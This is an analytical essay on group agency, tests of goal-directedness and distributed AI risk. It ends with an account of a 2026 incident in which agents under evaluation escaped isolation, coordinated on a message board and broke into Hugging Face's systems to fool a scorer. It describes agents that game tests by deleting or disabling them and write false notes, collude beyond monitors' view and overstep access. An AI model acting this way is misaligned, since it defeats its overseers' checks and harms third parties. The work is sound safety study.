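Majority voting meets the three conditions, and so does a rule that requires unanimity or two thirds. List and Pettit regard systematicity as the condition most open to dispute. The premise-based rule gives it up, since the group votes on the premises and infers the conclusion from them.

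A group can avoid inconsistency in other ways. It can give one member the final say, which breaks anonymity. Or its members may differ only along a single scale, say from the strictest reviewer to the most lenient. Majority voting then produces the views of the member in the middle, which are consistent because one member holds them all. A group can also give up completeness and judge a question only when support exceeds (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of questions. With three questions that means more than two thirds, so three reviewers would have to be unanimous. In the example they would reach no views and presumably leave the code unchanged. List and Pettit think that most groups that follow this rule would get very little done.

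The theorem doesn't prove that groups have minds, and it doesn't apply to every group of AI agents. In many of them, an orchestrating agent divides the work and decides on the result, so the group doesn't meet the anonymity condition. Its output may still differ from what any member would have produced, for instance because a summary omitted something, but voting doesn't cause that difference.

### From a verdict to a purpose

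A goal has to guide action over time, so a single verdict that most members reject is not yet a goal. Pettit moves from verdicts to goals by considering groups with a purpose, whose past decisions restrict what they can sensibly do next.

He describes a political party that decides by majority vote. In March it promises not to raise taxes, in June it promises to spend more on defence, and in September it votes on other spending. Each member may have a workable budget in mind, but a majority may still favour increasing the other spending, which would leave the party with promises it can't pay for. If it tolerates this, it becomes a laughing-stock. So it has to let its earlier decisions settle many later ones, however its members would vote on them afresh.

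Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason". He argues that a group that does it has beliefs and intentions of its own, because it forms, keeps and acts on them in the consistent way we expect of anything we credit with a mind. He calls such a group a person of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", because it has no senses or feelings and thinks only about matters related to its purpose.

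The party stays consistent because voters would otherwise ridicule it. Agents that share a file of decisions may stay consistent because every new instance reads the file before starting. A decision made on Monday then constrains an instance that starts on Thursday and never saw the reasons for it. This can keep a long project on course, but it can also preserve a mistake.

An older view, which Pettit takes from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, is that saying a group believes something just means that all or most of its members believe it. The worker-owned company is a counterexample, if we accept that its decision is an intention. Some philosophers accept the voting results but hold that a group's intention is whatever a fixed rule such as majority voting yields from its members' attitudes. On their view, groups can hold contradictory intentions, and group agency isn't rational in the way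 a person's is. A group with contradictory intentions would be bad at pursuing any goal, including a harmful one.

Pettit holds that a group's judgments depend entirely on its members' judgments and their readiness to follow the procedure. If someone copied both, the copy would have the same group judgments. The difference between the group and its members comes from the procedure. For the three AI reviewers, the procedure is a short script that counts their answers, and they may have no information about it. Latour would have treated the script as another member of the group. An engineer who changes the script can reverse what the group does without changing the reviewers.

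Pettit also thinks the individual human being always has priority. A clerk decides whether to act for the firm or refuse, and can usually resign. An AI reviewer may decline to give an answer, but its answer is only an input to the script, and it may never learn that the code it voted against was released anyway.

### When prediction is evidence of agency

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, he goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. He thinks that firms, animals and some robots meet this definition, and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

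The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to recognize such agents from outside, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as if it had beliefs and goals. If this usefully predicts a wide range of its behaviour, Dennett counts the thing as an intentional system. The stance works for people and complex animals but adds nothing for a volcano, which we predict better from physics.

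Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that such descriptions pick out something real. Roughly, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the short description makes some errors. Suppose a group of agents leaves a log of ten thousand edits to a company's files. "They are moving the customer records to the new database" is far shorter than the log. It also lets us predict that if a transfer fails tonight, some agent will try it again. If no such summary improves on the log, the group has no common goal.

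One objection is that we can predict something by treating it as an agent even when it isn't one. A glove puppet's movements are easy to predict if we suppose it wants to catch a stolen sausage, but the agent is the puppeteer. Similarly, a group of AI agents may seem to share a plan only because one person gave them all the same instruction, and a careful observer would trace the plan to that person.

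List agrees that the two are different. He treats successful prediction as good evidence that something meets his three conditions, but not as what makes it an agent. Someone closer to Dennett could reply that the puppet fails a wider test, because it stops chasing sausages when the puppeteer goes home. In practice, then, both would want predictions that hold when circumstances change, and would test the agents after the person who instructed them has stopped giving orders. They would still disagree about a system that behaved like an agent in every circumstance but had no inner states of the right kind. That disagreement matters a great deal in the philosophy of mind, but less for practical problems such as dealing with a system that is deleting someone's files.

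List adds that treating a collective as an agent must explain something we couldn't explain otherwise. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations model states as strategic players. He argues that if an explanation can't do without a property, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, as we do with gravity. The reason is only provisional because a model can be convenient and still be wrong about what is inside the firm. Workers on strike don't meet his requirement, even though they act together, because their individual aims explain the strike. The claim that "AI wants to spread into every workplace" doesn't meet it either, because the competing aims of companies and buyers explain the spread without a single AI actor.

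### What a misaligned goal would take

A composite can do great harm without having any goal that its members lack. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. List recalls that an inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, yet no individual seemed to bear enough legal responsibility. The company was dangerous, but it was not aiming at a shipwreck. If a manager had corrected the procedures, nothing in the company would have worked to bring the danger back.

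A misaligned goal is one that a system pursues although its designers or overseers did not intend it and would reject it. A bad result is not enough to establish such a goal. The system has to keep pursuing the same outcome when disturbed, so that it tends to find another route when someone blocks one. For the goal to belong to the composite, this pursuit must also continue when individual parts are replaced. The composite also needs enough capability for its persistence to matter.

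Suppose a scaffold meant to produce working software keeps starting coding agents until a project's tests pass. One agent can't fix a bug, so it deletes the test that reveals it and writes in the shared notes that the test was out of date. An engineer restores the test, but the next agent reads the note and deletes the test again. The engineer then forbids deletions, and a later agent changes a setting so that the test never runs. Each agent's work looks reasonable given what it started with, but together the agents keep returning to a clean test report whether or not the software works, and the engineer's corrections only change how they get there.

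This composite arguably meets List's conditions. The notes represent, though wrongly, how things are, the rule that keeps starting agents supplies the motive, and the agents' tools let the composite act. Its goal may be just the designers' own goal, badly stated, but they would still reject it if they saw what it led to.

Replacing parts to find the cause needs care when every agent runs on the same model. Swapping one instance for another changes very little, and the habit of deleting awkward tests may come from the weights. The engineer learns more by putting in a different company's model. If the deletions continue, the trouble probably lies in the notes and the stopping rule, and she should rewrite the scaffold. If they stop, it probably lies in the first model, or in how that model reacts to this arrangement, and she should stop using that model.

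Capability is the easiest requirement for a composite to meet. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of four agents producing a financial report. One coordinates, another searches for company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together they can write the report, which none of them could do alone. This division of labour doesn't give the group a goal beyond the report, but if the group did acquire one, it would pursue that goal with the skills of all four agents.

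### Risk without a single agent

Most work on AI safety has focused on individual systems. Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind think this could lead researchers to miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass work to one another. Part of their argument is that a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and few customers will pay for the most powerful model every time.

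An earlier version of the idea is credited to Eric Drexler. In his model of Comprehensive AI Services (2019), superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many modular services with bounded tasks than from one all-purpose agent. If he is right, people could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without building a single system with open-ended goals. That is a reason for some optimism, but less so if the services can combine into something that has such goals.

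Tomašev and his colleagues distinguish markets, where prices coordinate many separate decisions, from groups that function as agents, with beliefs and goals that differ from their members'. An automated firm would be a group agent, and a crowd of trading programs would be a market. Both could have abilities that no member has, but only the firm would fit List and Pettit's account of group agency.

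Tomašev and his colleagues also warn that a patchwork might become generally capable without anyone noticing. This could happen slowly as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. They propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would still count the whole as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans for a few narrow or physical tasks.

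They are more hopeful about risk than this may suggest. They argue that a multi-agent system might be easier to govern than one opaque mind, because overseers could watch the transactions between agents. They want each agent to be safe individually, and they also want the agents to work within a controlled market that ties each agent's identity to a legal owner, keeps tamper-proof records, and automatically slows everything down when activity spikes.

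That depends on the transactions showing what matters. Tomašev and his colleagues acknowledge that price algorithms, like those in Campedelli's examples, can collude without exchanging messages by watching the market, so even a perfect record of messages would contain nothing suspicious. They also note that copies of one model may coordinate better because they are less likely to be misaligned with one another. That helps if the model's goals are good, but if they are bad, agreement among the copies removes one of the main obstacles to acting on them.

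In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single human or automated agency is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts of it. He gives wars and economies as obvious examples. In his stories, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and competitive pressure to produce keeps it going.

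Such a process resists disturbance and survives the replacement of its parts. If one company slows down to protect people, its competitors take its customers. But the process has no beliefs or plan, so it fails List's definition, and a regulator would have nobody to negotiate with. Critch proposes studying these processes directly and finding ways to make them safe, because making each agent safe could leave the pressure unchanged.

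If each company's AI faithfully serves its shareholders, and the shareholders don't want to die, it isn't clear at which point the companies begin to spend resources against their owners' interests. To explain this, the story needs some harm that each company does to everyone else. Tomašev and his colleagues give a small example. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive notes makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, and loses almost nothing itself. They suggest charging a fee for redundant entries. It is disputed whether harms of this kind could grow until they threatened humanity, and Critch's stories illustrate the possibility without showing how likely it is.

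If he and Tomašev are right about the parts, an inspector could certify every agent and still have no assurance about the whole. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, identifies this gap between checking agents and assuring systems. The three reviewers are a small example. Each could pass an audit of its reasoning, but if two voted to hold code back and the third voted to release it, the script that counts the votes would still release it.

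## Tests of whether an AI system acts as one agent

An inspector who wants assurance about a whole system has to test the whole system. Several research groups have proposed tests that don't require their subject to be a body, a program or a person. An observer can run the same test on one instance, on a group of instances with its scaffold, or on a company. But the observer has to choose the system's boundary before testing, and that choice can change the result.

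### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would charge another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A good result alone doesn't make something an agent. They give the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and stops the water as well as any valve, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

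Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenters then change one fact and let the mouse learn about it over repeated trials. If they move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should go left. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side, it should aim left in order to reach the right. A mouse that switches both times passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well before the changes, but it fails.

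A further test separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops adjusting to the ice. If the mouse still adjusts in order to reach the right-hand square, it seems to value the square itself.

A coding agent that makes tests pass could be aiming at working software or just at a clean test report. To find out which, an engineer could tell the agent that a person will try the software by hand and nobody will read the report, and then change which edits lead to a clean report. If the agent keeps choosing the edits that lead to a clean report, it treats the report as an end in itself.

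Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies who makes which decisions and what each decision-maker is trying to achieve. Every agent must choose the best available action in every situation, and the experimenters must be able to alter every link and make the agent aware of the change. Real coding agents don't fully meet these conditions, so one that fails to adapt may still have a goal. It may not have noticed the change or worked out how to respond.

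### One coding agent, three boundaries

If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Such a program usually doesn't adapt once training is finished, though the training process does. They think this is useful because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

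Agents built on language models are harder to classify than a thermostat. Their weights are just as fixed, but their context changes while they work. Suppose an agent is repairing a shop's checkout program, and an engineer changes a command so that it discards files instead of saving them. If the agent reads the resulting error message, it will often try another way within seconds.

Whether the instance's policy has changed depends on how long a round lasts. One could object that it hasn't, because only the text is new and the same weights would respond to the same text in the same way. But in the repeated version of the mouse's game, the mouse's policy is the rule it brings to a round after learning from earlier ones. If a round is one command, the instance brings a different rule to the next round. If a round is a whole job, every new instance starts with the same rule, unless a memory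 file passes on what an earlier one learned.

The table is a thought experiment that applies the definition to a coding agent at three boundaries. Kenton and colleagues did not run it.

| Boundary | Change in what actions lead to | Does the system adapt? | How soon? | What does the adaptation serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | A command discards files instead of saving them | Often, if the effect shows up in its context | Seconds or minutes | The job it has been given |
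| Model plus training process | Deleting a test now loses points in training | Yes, because further training makes deletion rarer | Weeks or months | The training score |
| Company | Customers pay for each repaired bug instead of for each word | Yes, through new prices and training targets | Months | Revenue, among other things |

A change that matters at one boundary may not matter at another. An instance in the middle of a customer's project has no information about the new training score, and the training process doesn't respond to the new prices until someone at the company changes the scoring. So whether the coding agent counts as an agent depends on where the boundary is drawn. An engineer who wants to know whether the deletions will stop tonight has to test the instance and its scaffold, while a regulator worried about next year's model learns more from the training process and the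 company.

The choice of boundary can also change how many agents an analysis finds. In a common reinforcement learning design, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which predicts the reward. When Kenton and colleagues model every part, they find two agents with different goals. The actor tries to follow the critic's advice, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. When they leave out the internal details, they find one agent that tries to influence the world to get more reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but Kenton and colleagues warn against a mixed description that treats only the critic as an agent, because an analyst could wrongly conclude from it that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward.

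The procedure can also merge separate agents. When a human and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error that arises because the case breaks one of their assumptions. The procedure would presumably also merge several instances working towards a shared outcome, whether or not they coordinate, which is a reason not to treat a shared goal as proof that instances act as one agent.

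*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for today's AI systems under the name "functional agency". The term refers to how a system behaves and leaves open whether it has experiences.

### Agent or device?

Sometimes an observer can't change anything and has only a record of what a system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation for such cases. They compare two kinds of description. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and an agent acts to reach a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

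$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here *M_g* is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration. *M_d* is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over all the reaction rules under consideration.

One test compares two descriptions of a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the results favoured the device description by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 900 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest route took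 36, they favoured the agent description by nearly 100,000 to one. The clumsy route was stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it was a longer journey to a place that is hard to reach by simple reactions.

The triangle started towards the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If the observer assumed that an agent keeps one goal, describing the triangle as a device fitted its path better than describing it as an agent. If the observer allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description fitted much better. A coding agent that leaves one bug to fix another could likewise look like a device to someone who expects a single goal.

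The formula always divides the probability between two options, even if neither fits. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the device description got 92%, even though it also predicted the moves badly. The observer also has to supply the list of possible goals. If the triangle had been trying to stay away from all the balloons, none of the four goals would have described it well. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so their method doesn't determine where the boundary of "the AI" lies.

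Orseau and colleagues' method and Kenton and colleagues' definition in *Discovering Agents* can disagree about whether a network with fixed weights is an agent. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that chooses good moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while saying that it wants to win takes only a few words, so Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites description as an agent. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a fixed network as one. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would presumably go on playing for more. Treating it as trying to win is therefore a safe way to predict its moves under the usual rules, but not under the changed ones.

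### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two-way choice with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we suppose that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

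*U* is the supposed goal, π is the system's actual behaviour, *D* is a decision with |*D*| options, and Pa_D is the information available when the system makes that decision. Each π^maxent models something that pursues *U* with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses whichever model predicts the behaviour best.

Suppose a mouse knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of its behaviour gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess between the two options averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour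 is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

The same arithmetic works for a coding agent that can either fix a bug or delete the test that reveals it. If it fixes the bug 80% of the time, its score for the goal of working software is 0.19. The score is the same if it deletes the test 80% of the time, so the observer also has to check which option the agent favours. Its score for the goal of a clean report is zero in both cases, because both options produce a clean report and the agent's choice is no evidence about whether it wants one. To detect that goal, the observer would need a situation where only one option produces a clean report.

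MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal near a cliff while the wind pushes it about. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because easier success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

The formula doesn't require the decisions to come from one body, so an observer could include decisions from several instances. But the score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it wouldn't be very informative to score a language model with respect to its own text. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer doesn't measure the outcome the system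 is pursuing. Computing the score requires the ability to run different policies in the same environment, and may be impractical for large systems. The score only covers the circumstances of the test, so a goal that predicts behaviour well there may not predict it elsewhere.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) claims to find conceptual and technical problems in this definition, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The dependence on the observer's choices supports that conclusion if an objective measure must give one number for each system. It is a weaker objection to using the measure for narrower comparisons, because two inspectors who agree on the boundary, the decisions and the outcome can calculate the same score and check whether it changes after they retrain the agent.

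### Consistent failures and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how AI systems fail. One possibility is that they consistently pursue the wrong goal, and another is that they are a "hot mess" whose failures don't serve any goal. To distinguish the two, they gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

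Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error across all tasks that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

Suppose two coding agents each have to pass two tests. One always passes the first test and never the second. The other passes each test half the time. Both have an average error of 0.5. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second agent's error is half bias and half variance, so its incoherence is 0.5. Running the second agent again might therefore give a better result, while the first would get the same result every time.

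Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs, and safety questions. On all of them, the models' failures were less consistent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions.

Longer reasoning could simply be a sign of harder questions. But when runs on the same question were split at the median length, the longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but this doesn't show that length causes the incoherence. A run may become long because the model went astray early on.

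The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

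The paper concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make misaligned goals less of a concern, though accidents would remain one. But its measure compares separate runs, so it can't show whether the actions in a single run serve one purpose.

The arithmetic for a single software test shows why this matters. If an agent passes the test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its incoherence is therefore

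$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

An agent that passes a test nine times out of ten has an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, whatever it did in the failed run. Suppose that in one run out of ten an agent deletes an awkward test, writes a false explanation in the notes and deletes the test again after an engineer restores it. If we count the deletion as the error, 90% of that error is variance, even though the agent followed a plan in that run. When a single bad run can cause the harm, such as leaking a customer database, how consistently the agent acts within that run may matter more than how often such runs happen.

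This arithmetic doesn't explain all the results. On easy questions, for example, the larger models made fewer errors and their remaining errors were more consistent. The models date from 2025 and are several generations behind systems such as Fable 5.2 and Astra, so the results may not apply to newer models.

Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, no serious mistakes in the training objectives. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more reliably. The scaffold that restarts agents until it gets a clean test report is a case like this.

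The balance between bias and variance can also change with where the agent's boundary is drawn. In an experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from up to 32 attempts at the same question. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same. If a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8, its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.8. With 32 attempts, the combined answer has a variance of 0.025 and an incoherence of about 0.11. So a group that pools its members' answers can make fewer mistakes than they do, but repeat the remaining ones much more consistently. Averaging is harder when the agents act, because they can't always undo an action and try it again.

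Each answer in this method is an independent attempt, but agents that read one another's notes can pass on their errors. The group's variance may then not fall in the same way, and a mistake in a shared file can bias the whole group.

### Consistent preferences

A model could fail unpredictably at hard tasks and still have stable preferences about outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models for such preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

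Then they tried to explain the choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Because the answers vary, the utility of each outcome is a bell curve with a mean *m* and a variance *v*. The chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* depends on how far apart the two means are, compared with the spread of the curves:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}, \qquad \Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi(d)$$

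Φ(*d*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *d*. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If one set of means and variances predicts choices that the researchers held back, the choices are consistent with a single ranking.

The fit was better for larger models. One check was for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a painting, the painting to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

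Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Their preferences were sometimes disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own values had changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

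Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI models. Their results are good evidence that the models' answers have a structure, because contradictory answers would not fit a single ranking so well. They are weaker evidence that the models have values, since a printed restaurant guide can also rank hundreds of restaurants consistently, and it has no preferences. The models also had to choose one option, so a model with no preference could show this only by answering inconsistently. Larger models' utilities resembled one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is a driving factor. Opinions in that text could shape the rankings without becoming the goals of an agent.

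Researchers could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity while it processed a description of an outcome, so its ranking of outcomes is not just an effect of how the question was asked. But finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it to decide what to do. The evidence consists mainly of what models say they prefer, and a coding agent that says it would rather protect a customer's data may still delete it.

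*The Hot Mess of AI* finds that capable models often become less consistent, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measure different things. Choosing between two short descriptions is a brief task, and combining many answers averages out much of the variation. A long software repair gives an agent many chances to drift, and the outcome usually depends on a single run. A model could therefore rank outcomes clearly and still be bad at bringing about the ones it ranks highest.

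A company can also change a model's instructions without changing its weights. Mazeika and colleagues tested models that answered questions, but an instance in a scaffold has a role, tools and a job to finish, and these could determine its behavior instead of the model's ranking of outcomes. To find out, a researcher would have to give an agent tasks in which it must give up something, such as time or part of its score, to get a highly ranked outcome.

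### When a group is more than its members

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl asks whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes his experiment, in which groups of ten agents play a number game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total is too high or too low, not one another's guesses or the size of the group.

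The game is hard for agents that all react the same way. Suppose the target is 50 and the total is 47. If all ten agents respond to "too low" by adding one, the total becomes 57. If all ten then respond to "too high" by subtracting one, it returns to 47, and the cycle could repeat forever. To succeed, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs. This may be especially difficult for copies of one model because they tend to respond alike.

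Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that the parts carry only in combination. If two people each toss a coin, we need to see both coins to know whether they match. A group of agents has synergy over time when the agents' combined state helps predict what the group will do next in a way that no single agent's state does.

In one experiment, groups of agents were assigned at random to three conditions. Groups in the control condition had strong synergy over time but little coordination between the agents, so synergy alone does not show that a group acts as one. Instructing agents to think about the other agents made the groups' behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when the agents worked towards a common result while behaving differently from one another.

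This is more direct evidence of cohesion than a good score would be, because a group can also score well through one strong member. But it comes from a small game with older models such as GPT-4.1. Riedl also set the target himself, so even perfect coordination would have shown only that the group could pursue a number he had chosen.

### Goals nobody assigned

The same limit applies to most evidence that AI systems are coherent. A coding agent that works on a bug for hours, keeps useful notes and recovers from its mistakes is coherently pursuing a job that a user gave it. To have a goal of its own, it would have to keep pursuing, across different jobs, something that nobody assigned. The preferences in *Utility Engineering* come closest to this, because nobody asked the models to adopt that ranking, but they show up mostly in answers to questions.

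An experiment could combine several of these tests. Suppose that an agent copies its notes to a folder the user can't delete. While it repairs software, it may only be guarding against losing its work. The researchers could then give it unrelated jobs, such as planning a trip or checking invoices, and make the copies useless for all of them. If the agent stops copying, the copies were only serving the jobs. If it continues even when copying slows it down and lowers its score, the assigned goal doesn't easily explain its behaviour. The researchers would still have to rule out habit, for example by blocking access to the folder. An agent that is trying to preserve its notes should then look for another place to put them, while one that only repeats a learned step will fail or give up.

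The researchers can test whether the copying comes from the model or its scaffold by swapping in another model, as with the deleted tests.

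## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach, taken apart

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could later read what the agents had written to one another, and some agents stopped or handed over their work while others carried on. This evidence helps show which part of the network, if any, had a goal of its own, although the breach was not designed as an experiment and had no control group.

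### How one attacker became seven hundred agents

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their own research systems, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel access credentials they had found there. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. The programmer Simon Willison calls this discovery his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

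OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July in a post whose title included the phrase "security incident during model evaluation", which mentions no attacker. Journalists did refer to an attacker, as in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and still attributed them to "an agent" driven by OpenAI's models, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. One investigator, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

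His use of the singular was reasonable given Hugging Face's record of what reached its own servers, much of which could have come from one busy intruder. OpenAI had records of the agents' messages and reasoning, and two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days there reading them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

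The total number of agents gets less attention than the smaller counts. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the message board. Most instances of the models involved did not join any collective, perhaps because they had easier tasks or less time. A sentence such as "OpenAI's AI attacked Hugging Face" leaves these instances out.

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day as Wijk and colleagues, and called the breach the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization. Fortune covered both reports that day and still called the breach "the rogue AI incident".

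### What the agents seemed to be after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the flag. The instructions prohibited getting it any other way.

Many tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

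Within hours of the board's first message, agents on it had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some of them had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked.

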